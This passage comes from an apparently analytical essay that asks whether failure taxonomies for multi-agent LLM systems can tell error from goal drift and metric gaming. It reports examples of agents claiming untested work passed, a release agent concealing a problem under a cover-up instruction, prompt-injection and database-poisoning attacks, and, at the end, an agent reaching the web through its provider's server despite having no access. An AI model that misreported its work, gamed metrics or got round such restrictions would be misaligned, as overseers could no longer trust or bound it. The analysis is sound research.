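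FM-2.3 would also miss some cases if it were used as a drift label. The programmer agent that came to pursue speed and replaced its code with a call to a fast library has changed its objective, but it hasn't visibly left the task of writing `is_prime`. An annotator would most naturally record the forbidden import under FM-1.1. Arike and colleagues could measure drift in their stock-trading agents because they had a run without pressure to compare with, but MAST annotators usually have one trace and no baseline.

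Some later work applies the word "drift" to other MAST labels. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), which diagnoses failures from the pattern of communication between agents, groups specification violations, inconsistency and reasoning-action mismatch under "Semantic Drift". It puts role violations under "Coordination Stall" and verification failures under "Verification Misalignment". The grouping is harmless as description, which is its only purpose, but using the size of the "Semantic Drift" group as a rate of goal drift would count the unfinished chess program and every other missing requirement. The tester's false report would appear under "Coordination Stall" because the tester breached its role and under "Verification Misalignment" because it skipped the tests, whatever the cause.

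### Could a mismatch between reasoning and action reveal concealment?

An agent that games a metric may hide it, and FM-2.6 (reasoning-action mismatch) looks like the label that would apply. It is the only one of the fourteen labels whose definition compares an agent's reasoning with its actions.

Yet FM-2.6 can miss a clear case of gaming. A tester might log the reasoning "I haven't tested this, but the planner will accept it if I say that I have" and then report that all tests pass. A strict annotator would find no mismatch between reasoning and action, because the tester did what it reasoned it should do. The contradiction is between its reasoning and the content of its report. By contrast, a tester that writes "I should run the tests", loses track of the task and reports success does get the label, though it may only have made a mistake. Annotators could reduce the problem by also comparing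 reasoning with reports, but the definition doesn't include that comparison.

Cemri and colleagues illustrate FM-2.6 with the HyperAgent navigator, which worked out a fix for pylint but sent the planner only the location of the code. The navigator literally withheld information, but it had nothing obvious to gain, since the planner then had to look for a fix the navigator already had. More likely, the navigator interpreted its job as finding code and reported what it took the planner to be asking for. Its role prompt and reply format could help test this explanation, as could a follow-up question. If the planner asks whether the navigator knows how to fix the bug and the navigator describes the fix, it wasn't concealing anything. A denial would be much more serious evidence of concealment, but no MAST label distinguishes it from the original omission.

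Withholding information may also be the right thing to do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies teams whose agents act for different people, called principals, and keep some information private. It compares its own failure modes with MAST's and marks some of the matches as "reframed" because the MAST mode changes meaning when an annotator scores it against a particular principal. If an agent keeps its user's budget from a seller's agent, someone reading the whole trace might consider it uncooperative, while the user might consider it loyal. Any judgement about gaming has the same problem, because it depends on what somebody intended.

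FM-2.6 is the most frequent of the labels discussed here, but it can include many innocent mistakes, so its frequency doesn't indicate how often agents deceive each other.

### Disobedience in runs that succeeded

If agents game a metric by breaking instructions, the disobedience label should appear in successful runs, perhaps more often than in failed ones. Cemri and colleagues labelled ChatDev and MetaGPT runs blind, which allows a rough check. The counts in this table are reconstructed from their percentages.

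| System | Successful runs with FM-1.1 | Failed runs with FM-1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 20% (2 of 10) | 25% (5 of 20) |
| MetaGPT | 33.3% (4 of 12) | 16.7% (3 of 18) |

MetaGPT shows the pattern that gaming would produce and ChatDev does not, but neither result is strong evidence. If MetaGPT's seven labels were assigned at random to its thirty runs, four or more would fall among the twelve successes about 27% of the time. Across both systems, the label appears in 6 of 22 successes and 8 of 38 failures, a very small difference.

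In each of the six successful runs, the judge found disobedience and the success check found nothing wrong. The check may have been loose. The prime-number tests never look for imports, so a solution that uses `math` passes them, and the programmer may have gained nothing by importing it. It is also possible that the agents obeyed and the judge was wrong. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gives some reason to take this seriously. Several LLM judges received the same final responses, correct answers and failure definitions, and they could still disagree about how to attribute a failure in detail.

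The agents may also have disobeyed mid-run and recovered before the end. *MASIF* (2026) studies errors that don't decide the outcome, and looks for them in both successful and failed traces because a team can recover from a mistake as well as pass it on. MAST labels apply to the whole trace, so a trace could receive FM-1.1 for an early draft with the wrong input format, even if a reviewer had it corrected two rounds later.

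Only the remaining case is gaming, where the agents scored because they broke the instruction and would have scored lower if they had followed it. To check, a reader would have to identify the broken instruction in each of the six runs and work out whether following it would have lowered the score. That is much less work than labelling 1,642 traces. Innocent explanations are unlikely for the altered problems of Zhong and colleagues because every pass violates the problem description, which is not guaranteed on ordinary benchmarks.

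### Labels that occur together

A combination of labels might identify a cause that a single label can't. For example, skipped tests, a breach of role and early termination might together indicate metric gaming. Cemri and colleagues calculated how strongly the labels correlate across traces, on a scale where 0 means that one label gives no information about another and 1 means that they always occur together. The correlations range from 0.17 to 0.32 between the three categories and reach 0.63 between individual failure modes.

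Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Any two of MAST's three categories share at most 10% of their variation, which counts in MAST's favour as a description, since categories that always rose and fell together would be redundant. The most closely related pair of failure modes shares about 40%.

Neither figure supports a signature. All the correlations between categories are positive, which could have many causes. A hard task can cause agents to fail in several ways in the same run. A long run gives every failure more chances to occur. A judge that has found one fault may be more likely to find others. Gaming would also have this effect, since the tester's one false report received labels from two categories. It would have received FM-2.6, from a third category, if the tester had first reasoned that it must run the tests. Low correlations don't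 imply separate causes either, because the same cause can produce a skipped test in one run and a broken constraint in another.

Cemri and colleagues warn that automated judges may conflate the causes of failures that tend to occur together. The warning applies to their own figures, because o1 assigned most of the labels. The 0.63 may reflect partly failures that do occur together and partly the judge's trouble telling them apart. Repeating the calculation on traces labelled only by people would give an idea of how much each contributes. It still wouldn't show motive unless someone had first established the cause of each failure independently.

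### Attacks under the same labels

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) knew what caused the failures they studied because they had produced them. In *LumiMAS*, they built a monitor for multi-agent systems and tested it on seven applications with deliberate faults. In one, a malicious web page led an agent to follow one deceptive link after another. In others, they planted false documents in a database that the agents consulted, or added a hidden condition to the prompt that changed an agent's behaviour when the condition matched the agent's name.

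They then matched these attacks to MAST's definitions. They assigned FM-1.1 to the malicious web page and to a prompt meant to exhaust the system's resources, and FM-1.2 to the hidden condition. FM-2.3 covers injected prompts, malicious web pages, poisoned databases and hallucination, a model's unforced invention of facts. FM-2.6 covers poisoned databases and hallucination. They did not use annotated traces for the matching, so other readers might assign some of the labels differently. Even so, the matching adds injected instructions to the possible causes of a failure labeled as disobedience, and it puts both deliberate attacks and spontaneous mistakes under FM-2.3.

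Solomon and colleagues' results with a classifier support the same conclusion. The classifier, a language-model agent, read the log of a suspicious run and chose a cause from a fixed list. It correctly identified 78% of bias cases but tended to mistake attacks for hallucinations. They connect these mistakes with task derailment. An agent under attack can produce coherent text that departs only slightly from the task, and they conclude that deceptive intent is hard to distinguish from "naturally occurring drift".

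Their "drift" includes ordinary reasoning errors, and the intent in question belongs to an attacker outside the team, so the result doesn't directly concern an agent that games its own metric. It is still discouraging, because injection should be among the easier causes to spot. An injected agent has read text that doesn't belong in its input, while gaming leaves no such text. The agents in these tests ran on small models from 2024 and early 2025, and a stronger classifier might do better.

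The same experiments suggest that execution data, such as running times and the amount of text processed, might provide better evidence. To detect the malicious web page, Solomon and colleagues tried a program that used only this data, and it correctly classified 94% of runs as normal or faulty. An LLM judge that read the agents' inputs and outputs got 55% right, where guessing would give 50% because half the runs were normal. The attack made the agent loop, which was conspicuous in the timings. The program could detect that something was wrong but not identify its cause.

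### The defence that MAST is for debugging

Cemri and colleagues present MAST as a practical aid for developers who want to know where a system breaks and whether a change has helped. For that purpose, counting failure modes before and after the change is more useful than a success rate alone, and a developer may not care why the tester skipped its tests. If many runs are labeled FM-3.2, she can have the orchestrator run the tests in ordinary code, which works whether the tester was confused, drifting or gaming the metric.

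This defence is sound for repairs that take the decision away from the agent, but much weaker for repairs that leave the agent in charge. Suppose the developer instead adds a line to the tester's prompt requiring it to paste the test output into its report. A tester that had forgotten to run the tests will now run them, but one that was gaming the planner's approval might paste invented output. The judge could then stop recording FM-3.2, because the trace now seems to contain a check. If the developer keeps adjusting prompts until the judge reports fewer failures, she is using the judge's labels as a metric to optimize, and she will tend to keep whichever prompts produce failures that the judge can't detect.

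The defence also doesn't help people who want to know about the model rather than the system around it. Once a developer has moved the tests into the orchestrator, the tester's motives no longer matter for that system, but they still matter to someone deciding whether to use the same model in another team. The count for FM-3.2 might be zero in the repaired system while the model is still just as likely to report tests that it hasn't run.

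## Does disobedience come from the system's design, the model's ability or its aims?

An experiment that changes part of a system and measures it again might identify the cause of disobedience, which a label on one trace doesn't do. Suppose the programmer in the prime-number team keeps importing `math`. The cause is the team's design if the planner's summary leaves out the ban, and the model's ability if the programmer reads the ban but loses track of it while writing the code. The cause is the model's aims if the programmer remembers the ban but breaks it because one test has a tight time limit and the library is faster.

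Cemri and colleagues focus on the system's design and the model's ability. They trace FM-1.1 (disobey task specification) and FM-1.2 (disobey role specification) to flaws in roles and workflow, poor user prompts, and the limits of the underlying model. They think a well-designed system should reduce the harm from weak prompts and models by inferring what the user wants from a short, clear request. They also conjecture that better models alone won't remove the failures in MAST. They mention aims only in passing, listing "misalignment" among the model limitations that a critic might blame.

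### Two repairs to ChatDev

Their main evidence for design comes from changing a system while keeping its model. They tried two repairs on ChatDev, the simulated software firm, using two test sets. ProgramDev-v0 has 32 requests for programs such as a two-player chess game and a body-mass calculator, and HumanEval is OpenAI's benchmark of short Python functions.

The first repair was to rewrite the role prompts. The originals described the programmer, reviewer and tester mostly by their skills, while the new ones gave each a primary responsibility and a superior. In the new prompt, the tester was also instructed to include edge cases and avoid superficial ones. Originally, either agent could end a conversation, and the chief product officer sometimes ended it before the team had addressed all the customer's constraints. The researchers changed this so that only the superior agent, such as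 the chief executive, could end a conversation.

The second repair changed the topology, which is how the agents are arranged and the order in which work passes between them. ChatDev originally moved from one phase to the next without going back. After the repair, work can return for revision, and the process ends only when the chief technology officer agent confirms that the team has dealt with every review, or after a maximum number of rounds.

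Cemri and colleagues made similar repairs to a mathematics team built with AG2. The table gives the share of tasks each version completed correctly.

| Version | ChatDev, ProgramDev-v0 | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.75% ± 1.94 | 84.25% ± 1.86 |
| Improved prompts | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.75% ± 1.44 | 89.00% ± 1.38 |
| New topology | 40.6% | 91.5% | 85.50% ± 1.18 | 88.83% ± 1.51 |

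The gains on ProgramDev-v0 are only three and five tasks out of 32, from 8 solved by the original version to 11 and 13. Cemri and colleagues report no significance test for ChatDev. At best, the new topology solved the same eight tasks as the original and five more. If the two versions were equally good, all five differences would favour the same version about 6% of the time. The gains on HumanEval are only 0.7 and 1.9 points, perhaps because the original already solved nearly nine in ten of its problems.

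It is also unclear which changes produced the gains. The paper's introduction links the 9.4-point gain to giving the chief executive the final say, while a later passage attributes it to better role specifications in general. The new prompts contained both changes, along with the stricter instructions for the tester. The paper attributes the 15.6-point gain to an added check against the task's high-level objectives, but its account of the experiment describes the loop back through review. A developer who copied only the rule about the chief executive would have little reason to expect either gain.

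### Two repairs to a mathematics team

The AG2 results are statistically stronger. The researchers drew 200 problems from GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics problems altered to induce errors in models, and ran each version of the system six times. In the original team, a student agent worked with an assistant that could run Python. The improved prompt told the assistant to verify its solution step by step. In the new topology, one agent reasoned without tools, another wrote code, and a third, the verifier, compared their answers and was the only agent that could end the conversation.

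With GPT-4o, both repairs scored significantly higher than the original (p = 0.03 for each) on a Wilcoxon test, which compares two sets of results by rank. If the researchers paired the six runs, 0.03 is the lowest p-value possible, and the repaired team must have scored higher in every pair. With GPT-4, the improved prompt gained five points, but the new topology gained less than one (p = 0.4). The new topology therefore helped GPT-4o but made no clear difference to GPT-4, which is hard to explain by design alone.

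The new prompt also included a rule to return "None" when a problem lacked data, as the ribbon problem described earlier did. The original prompt had no such rule, so some of the five-point gain may come from telling the assistant how to answer unsolvable problems. That would still be an improvement in design, since it fixes a gap in the instructions, but the extra verification would account for less of the gain.

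These figures measure correct answers, and a team can get more answers right without obeying more instructions. Cemri and colleagues therefore had their LLM judge label runs from before and after the repairs. They report decreases across the failure modes and conclude that the topology changes worked better than the prompt changes in both systems. The success rates for AG2 don't support that ranking, since the improved prompt scored over four points higher than the new topology with GPT-4 and about the same with GPT-4o.

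### How far the design thesis reaches

Later work has sometimes presented the conjecture as a finding. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that 79% of the failures in MAST originate in specification and coordination "rather than from base-model limitations". In the current version of MAST, the labels in the first two categories add up to about 77% of the total, so the 79% is probably the same sum from an earlier version. If so, it is the share of labels filed under those two headings, which is not evidence of what caused the failures.

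MAST's selection of failures also favours design as the explanation. It concentrates on failures that better design, coordination or verification could reduce, and leaves out some that a single model shows when working alone. It therefore can't show what share of all failures design causes.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov raise a more useful objection to studies of this kind, which they take from Ao and colleagues (2026). When two architectures differ in tools, retrieved text or length of conversation, a better result may come from the extra information rather than from better coordination. Both repairs to ChatDev are open to this objection. The new tester prompt contains advice that the old one lacked, and the loop gives the agents more rounds to read and revise their work. A fair comparison would give the original ChatDev the same advice and number of rounds.

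Their own experiment shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of design. They kept the model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template fixed, and compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. Three of their five advance predictions about the pattern of forecasting errors held, but no difference between any two arrangements remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. A hundred questions are too few to show that coordination doesn't matter, and forecasting involves few instructions to disobey. Still, the result suggests that when agents have the same information, design may matter less than the ChatDev figures imply.

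### Changing the model and keeping the framework

If design alone explained disobedience, changing the model within the same framework would make little difference. In the 400 runs with open models, Cemri and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder (32 billion parameters) and CodeLlama (7 billion). For each pairing of model and framework, the table shows how many of the 100 traces the judge found to contain each kind of disobedience.

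| Label | ChatDev, Qwen | ChatDev, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-1.1 Disobey task specification | 35 | 76 | 12 | 94 |
| FM-1.2 Disobey role specification | 4 | 45 | 1 | 12 |

Within each framework, both models received the same tasks, role prompts and workflow, so the model must be part of the reason task disobedience rose from 12 traces to 94 in MetaGPT. A difference in ability is a good explanation, because a small model from 2023 will often lose track of requirements or fail to implement them. But the models also come from different developers and had different training, which may also have affected how much weight they give to instructions.

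Design also matters in the same data. MetaGPT had far less task disobedience than ChatDev when both ran Qwen, but more when both ran CodeLlama, and both gaps are too large to be chance. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT keeps agents to their specifications mainly through standard operating procedures, detailed working instructions in the role prompts. These procedures can only help a model that can follow them, which may be why MetaGPT lost its advantage with CodeLlama, the weaker model. A developer can't rank the two frameworks for obedience without knowing which model they will run.

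ChatDev had about four times as much role disobedience as MetaGPT with either model, though the counts for Qwen are tiny. ChatDev's pairs of agents with overlapping authority may make roles easier to overstep, whatever the model.

Comparisons using stronger models also give mixed results. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the categories for system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification. Cemri and colleagues attribute the verification result to ChatDev's dedicated review and testing phases. Within MetaGPT, GPT-4o had 39% fewer system design failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Cemri and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be better at following instructions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the newer model, so disobedience may not fall steadily from one generation to the next. However, the 39% difference is weak evidence about disobedience,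 because the system design category includes step repetition and failures to stop, which are both more common than FM-1.1.

A harder task can reveal the limits of a model's ability. For AG2 with GPT-4o, the average number of system design failures per trace was 0.53 on school mathematics and 1.19 on Olympiad problems. The team's design didn't get worse between the two, so difficulty seems to produce failures that MAST classifies as design failures. The two averages may not be directly comparable, however, because the paper's inventory of traces lists GPT-4o only for the Olympiad set, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the school problems.

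### MAST on the models of 2026

All the models in MAST's own traces date from February 2025 or earlier, but several groups have since applied the labels to newer ones. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Magentic-One. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the system solved 18% of tasks with Flash and 62% with Pro. That 44-point gain is nearly three times the best that Cemri and colleagues achieved by redesigning ChatDev, although the tasks differ and Pro also used a higher reasoning-effort setting. The result shows that model choice can matter a great deal to success, but not how much disobedience fell, because the researchers labeled only failed runs.

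Sowietzki and colleagues also let Flash do the work with occasional advice from Pro, and varied the rule for when the advice arrived. When it arrived at random moments, the main failure in 16% of the failed runs was FM-2.5, ignoring another agent's input. With the same models but a rule that had learned when advice tends to help, the share was 58%. The learned rule solved many more tasks, so fewer runs failed overall, but the number that failed mainly by ignoring advice still rose from roughly 17 to 44. They conclude that a profile of MAST labels describes the whole system rather than the models in it. This seems right, and it is equally a reason not to use such a profile to blame the design.

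*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trained three small models, two from Qwen3 and one from Gemma 3, to collaborate better, and labeled conversations from before and after the training. The share of conversations with a coordination failure fell from 67.8% to 62.0%, and the share with a verification failure fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. The share with a system design failure stayed at about 88%.

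This is only weak support for the claim that a better model can't fix a badly designed system. The training rewarded collaboration, and there is no particular reason to expect that to improve obedience to a task's constraints. The measure also counts a conversation if it has any of the category's five labels, so a fall in FM-1.1 wouldn't show up in any conversation that also repeated a step.

Two other papers from 2026 study agents that diagnose faults in computer services. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026), which Cemri co-wrote, presents MAST as a remedy for benchmarks that report whether an agent failed "but never why". MAST adds detail to a score, but identifying a failure mode does not fully explain why the agent failed. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) used MAST to describe how single agents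 on such tasks abandon plans and repeat tool calls. They also reordered an agent's investigation to follow paths from the symptoms to the root cause, without adding information. This improved the rate at which most repeated runs succeeded by 14–70%, depending on the model.

That result largely addresses the objection about extra information and is good evidence that workflow affects how well current models perform. The evidence is imperfect because an order chosen by someone who knows the root cause is itself a hint. The result also concerns correct diagnoses rather than obedience, and an agent can misdiagnose a fault while following every instruction.

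### What the data leave open about aims

A researcher could test whether an agent disobeys in order to score well by changing the metric and leaving the instructions alone. No MAST experiment did this. The repairs changed prompts and workflows, and the other comparisons changed models, frameworks or benchmarks. The data therefore can't establish whether agents gamed a metric.

The new ChatDev topology comes closest to testing the agents' aims, because the team now needs the chief technology officer's confirmation before it can finish. If agents had been settling for whatever ended the conversation, the stricter condition would have stopped that from working. But it also gave agents that were trying to do the task more chances to correct their work, so the success rate would rise whichever aim the agents had.

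A successful repair is weak evidence about an agent's aims, because the same repair can work for different causes. A rule that only the chief executive may end discussions works whether the product officer didn't know who should decide, misjudged when a discussion was complete, or had learned that ending it is the quickest way to finish the task. Clarifying the prompt is no better as a test, since stricter prompts also sharply reduced deliberate cheating in experiments by Zhong and colleagues.

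The gap between Qwen and CodeLlama is a little more informative, because more ability should reduce errors but not gaming. Qwen disobeyed much less often, which suggests that much of CodeLlama's disobedience was error. This doesn't explain why Qwen still disobeyed in 35 ChatDev traces. Some of those cases may be errors too, and a capable model that games a metric may leave fewer signs for the judge to find.

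An instruction that protects the metric would make motives easier to infer. The prompt that Jha and colleagues gave their diagnostic agents forbids them to read a file called `ground_truth.yaml`, whose name suggests it holds the expected answers. An agent that opened the file would be labeled FM-1.1, as would one that named a component in the wrong format. Yet opening the file would raise the agent's score, while using the wrong format would probably lower it. Counting the two separately would take an annotator little extra work and would give a first indication of whether agents disobey more often when it raises their score.

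### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Mistaking a design fault for a lack of ability mainly wastes money. If the planner leaves out the ban on imports, a better model in the programmer role still won't receive it. In the SWE-bench runs of Sowietzki and colleagues, the stronger model cost four times as much as the weaker one ($45.90 against $11.48 for each pass through the test set). Mistaking a lack of ability for a design fault wastes engineers' time, because they may keep rewriting role prompts for a model like CodeLlama, which disobeyed the task in most runs of both frameworks. Each instruction they add is also another that the model may lose track of.

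When a developer confuses design with aims, the harm depends more on the direction of the mistake. A developer who suspects gaming when the planner merely failed to pass on the ban may discard a sound model or pay for monitoring that finds nothing. But the imports will keep appearing, and someone may eventually search the messages for the ban. If the programmer really is gaming the tests and the developer treats this as a design fault, she might add a check that rejects any import statement. The programmer could then load the library in a way the check doesn't recognise, and she would have reason to believe the repair had worked because the visible failure was gone.

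The most dangerous confusion is between ability and aims, because the usual remedy for one problem can make the other worse. A developer who mistakes gaming for clumsiness will probably buy a more capable model, which may be better at finding loopholes and at writing reports that satisfy the tester. Mistaking clumsiness for gaming does less harm, but the developer might then hide the test results from the programmer agent to stop it from exploiting them, and an honest but weak agent needs those results to find its errors.

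## Do other taxonomies have a label for changed objectives or gaming?

A developer who finds MAST too coarse can choose among several other taxonomies. Some have a code whose name suggests a changed objective, such as "goal deviation" or "objective drift". None of the five taxonomies compared below has a code for specification gaming, although a 2026 taxonomy has two codes that come close.

### Labels for losing the objective

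In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled 148 traces from agents that research questions on the web or repair bugs in code repositories. A manager agent and a search agent shared the research, while a single agent did the repairs. Four annotators with debugging experience read each trace span by span, where a span is one logged operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool. They marked 841 errors and gave each a category, supporting evidence and an impact rating. TRAIL locates errors more precisely than MAST, whose labels apply to a whole run.

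Three of its categories overlap with FM-1.1 (disobey task specification). *Instruction non-compliance* means that the agent did something other than its assigned task. *Goal deviation* means that the system deviated from the task or a subtask, and *incorrect problem identification* means that it misunderstood one of them. Only the last definition includes a cause. The first two categories are hard to tell apart, because an agent that does something other than its task has also deviated from it. The programmer agent that came to pursue speed would fit either. Deshpande and colleagues explain goal deviation as poor recovery from a distraction, such as a badly configured environment or a hallucination, which is closer to an error than to adopting a new objective.

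TRAIL also has a code for memory lapses, *context handling failures*. In one published example, an agent printed an entire output despite an instruction not to print more than 500 characters. A MAST annotator would probably record a broken constraint (FM-1.1). The TRAIL annotator chose the memory code, which is more specific about the cause, but the attached note mentions only the same broken limit and no sign that the agent had forgotten it. The agent may have expected a short output, or remembered the limit and wanted the full text anyway.

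LLM judges also did very poorly on this code. Deshpande and colleagues scored eight models by F1, which combines the share of real errors a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The maximum score is 1. Nearly all the models scored 0.00 on context handling failures, and the best scored 0.18. On goal deviation, scores ranged from 0.05 or less to 0.70. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

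The human labels were checked only indirectly. Reviewers went over 63 of the traces and revised between 5% and 6% of the spans, which Deshpande and colleagues take as high agreement. But the reviewers were correcting existing labels, which usually produces fewer differences than labelling from scratch. Only 575 of the 1,987 spans in the dataset contain an error, so most of the unrevised spans probably had nothing to label. If every revision was to a span with an error, the reviewers revised nearly a fifth of the spans with errors.

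AgentRx, a dataset from Microsoft Research, has 115 failed runs. Its annotators locate the first step from which a run could no longer recover and give the failure one of nine categories, according to *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026). *AgentAtlas* adopts these categories with slightly different wording. Its *goal misinterpretation* category covers an agent that works on the wrong problem or misreads a constraint, while *constraint violation* covers one that breaks a policy, a permission or a user's constraint.

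This is a useful distinction that FM-1.1 doesn't make. A programmer that misreads the ban on imports has made an error, whereas one that understands the ban and breaks it may be gaming the tests. But to choose between the categories, an annotator has to know how the agent understood the ban, which often only its logged reasoning would show. *Unsafe trust of external content*, which covers malicious text that hijacks a run, is easier to apply because the text is in the trace.

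Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested eight models on 400 synthetic traces, but the test's list of categories omits goal misinterpretation. They also added fields for each mistake's source and impact, but neither has a value for a misunderstood goal or for a mistake that raises the agent's score. The test therefore gives no evidence that a model can recognise goal misinterpretation, the category closest to a changed objective.

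The label closest in name to goal drift is *objective drift* in *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which applies when an agent shifts away from the user's original objective. Sentry is software that monitors an agent and gives it advice when something goes wrong. A language model reads the task and the agent's five most recent cycles of reasoning, action and observation, then labels any failure it finds. Sentry uses the labels to look up advice in a playbook of repairs that have worked before.

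Sentry's objective drift label does not distinguish ordinary disobedience from a changed objective or gaming. In the playbook for a simulated online shop, one entry under this label is an instruction to reject products of the wrong size, colour or price. Choosing such a product is ordinary disobedience of the task specification. Another entry is an instruction not to optimise for popularity or low price when the user asked for specific attributes. An agent that does this may have a new objective, or it may be using popularity as a rough guide to what the user wants. If popular products also happened to score better, it could be gaming the metric.

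Five cycles is also a short window for detecting drift. Sentry could detect that the programmer's fast library conflicts with the written task, but not that the programmer had respected the ban a dozen rounds earlier. Ji and colleagues had a practical reason for the limit, since the average reward in the shop fell from 0.468 with five cycles to 0.384 with fifteen. In effect, their "drift" is distance from the task, measured without the baseline run that Arike and colleagues used.

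Two members of the research team checked Sentry's decisions on 200 excerpts. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89 on whether the agent needed help and 0.82 on whether it recovered. They also judged the quality of the advice, but they did not check the drift label.

### Naming an agent and a step instead of a cause

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) does not use cause codes. Its dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, annotators name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error, and explain the reason in their own words.

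An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned a failed run into a successful one. Formally, let τ be the trace of a run, with Z(τ) = 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′ be the same trace with agent *i*'s action at step *t* replaced by a correct one, the earlier steps unchanged, and the later steps adjusted so that they follow correctly. The error is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If a trace has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts.

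Suppose the programmer in the prime-number team writes a loop that counts 9 as a prime, and the tester then reports that all tests pass without having run any. Correcting either error would have saved the run, because a truthful report would have let the programmer fix the loop. Who&When would name the programmer and the loop because that error came first. The tester's false report would get no label, even though it might be the more worrying of the two.

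Zhang and colleagues' counterfactual definition does not separate the causes, because they change the agent's action but not its instructions or metric. Correcting the tester's report has the same effect whether the tester misread some output, drifted or was gaming the planner's approval. The annotators also judged from the log how the corrected run would have gone, without running it. Gradual drift fits the definition particularly badly, because when a dozen remarks about speed lead the programmer to abandon plain Python, it is hard to say which remark was the mistake.

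Naming the responsible agent is still an improvement on MAST, whose labels don't identify it. But it takes a lot of work. Three experts each spent between 23 and 31 hours annotating, and they had to settle the 15–30% of their annotations they were unsure about by discussion. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and the highest accuracy for identifying the exact step was 14.2%.

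### Why these schemes have no gaming code

Who&When and AgentRx contain only failed runs. A programmer whose code returns False for 7 passes all ten tests, so its run would count as a success and annotators would never see it. Gaming could still appear in such data when an agent wins a colleague's approval but fails the benchmark's own check. However, the most successful gaming is missing, so researchers who derive their categories from failed runs have little reason to create one for it.

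Sentry has a different limitation. Ji and colleagues designed it to work without access to rewards, so the model that assigns the labels is given neither the score nor the final result. It can detect that an agent broke a constraint but cannot directly determine whether the agent benefited. Since gaming by definition involves a high score, this model could at best identify suspected gaming.

### Agents that work for different people

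*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* presents A²-Failures, a taxonomy of 20 failure modes drawn from more than 2,500 runs. Each agent ran in a sealed container with private documents, tools and credentials, read a brief from its own principal, and could reach the others only by message. The 488 scenarios ranged from lawyers' agents preparing a document together to buyers' and sellers' agents negotiating a contract. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

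The researchers evaluated each run at three levels: what the environment recorded, whether the final product was correct, and how each agent treated its principal's interests in its messages. The environment's records let them check claims that can't be verified from the messages alone, such as an agent's claim that it has no web access.

The paper developed its modes by open coding, as MAST's creators did, after software had tagged the traces. People then checked the most important tags. The paper gives no figure for agreement between annotators, and it makes claims about which failures occur, not how often.

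An appendix matches the 20 modes to MAST's. Five are "shared" because they occur in both kinds of system. Six are "sharper" because the MAST mode becomes more acute between separate principals. Two are "reframed" because the MAST mode changes its meaning, and seven are "native" because they have no MAST counterpart. The paper calls the matching approximate, as can be seen in the modes nearest to MAST's disobedience labels.

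### When obeying is the failure

The appendix matches two nearly opposite modes to FM-1.1. In *scope distortion*, an agent that delegates work drops or changes a constraint it inherited, such as a price ceiling. The planner that leaves the ban on imports out of its summary does the same. In *instruction over evidence*, an agent keeps following a private instruction after receiving evidence against it.

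In one example of "instruction over evidence", a release agent with private instructions to cover up a problem had to file a decision on whether to ship a software release. When a security agent asked whether the release contained a certain suspect package, the release agent declined to answer. The security agent filed a decision to block the release, but the release agent filed a decision to ship it. The run still scored 0.88.

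It is odd to call this disobedience, since the release agent did what its private instructions required. But following them meant violating the procedure, under which the security agent's objection should have stopped the release. A MAST annotator has one task specification for the whole team, so "disobey" can only mean violating that specification. Here, however, the private instructions and the procedure are separate texts. The paper marks this match as "reframed".

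The same problem arises with the other reframed mode, withholding information. MAST treats this as a failure (FM-2.4) because agents that serve one user should normally share what they know. The A²-Failures counterpart is *private state in the conversation*, in which an agent discloses something its principal would have kept private. In one example, a seller's agent revealed its reservation price of $350,000, the limit it was negotiating against, while confirming the terms of a commercial lease. Its brief prohibited this, but the agreement still passed every outcome check.

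An agent can serve the party it works for by withholding information, as in the earlier example of the buyer's budget. Suppose the tester in the prime-number team worked for a client who wanted two of the tests kept secret. Refusing to discuss them with a contractor's programmer would respect the client's wishes and make the tests harder to game. An annotator who doesn't know whom the tester works for has no basis for choosing a label.

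The paper defines a conduct failure as acting against the principal's "legitimate interest" or the rules of the mechanism, such as an auction or an approval procedure, so the principal's wishes don't fully determine whether an agent has failed either. The release agent's principal wanted a cover-up, and the agent failed only because a cover-up isn't a legitimate interest. That is a reasonable moral judgement, but someone who thinks agents should always follow their briefs would blame the principal instead.

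We know more about the cause here than in a typical MAST trace because the researchers wrote the private instruction themselves. The release agent had its aim from the beginning, so it didn't drift, and we don't need to assume it was seeking a higher score.

### Going around a restriction

*Environment probing* means that an agent searches its surroundings for a workaround when it can't reach a goal legitimately. The paper matches it to FM-1.2 (disobey role specification) and calls it "sharper".

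In one set of scenarios, a team of agents had to report who won the 2026 World Cup final, which the models couldn't know from training. The researchers varied which agents had web access, and in one run none did. An analyst agent found that ordinary requests failed but that it could still reach its model provider's server, which it needed to run. It asked that server to search the web and got the answer, and the team scored 1.0.

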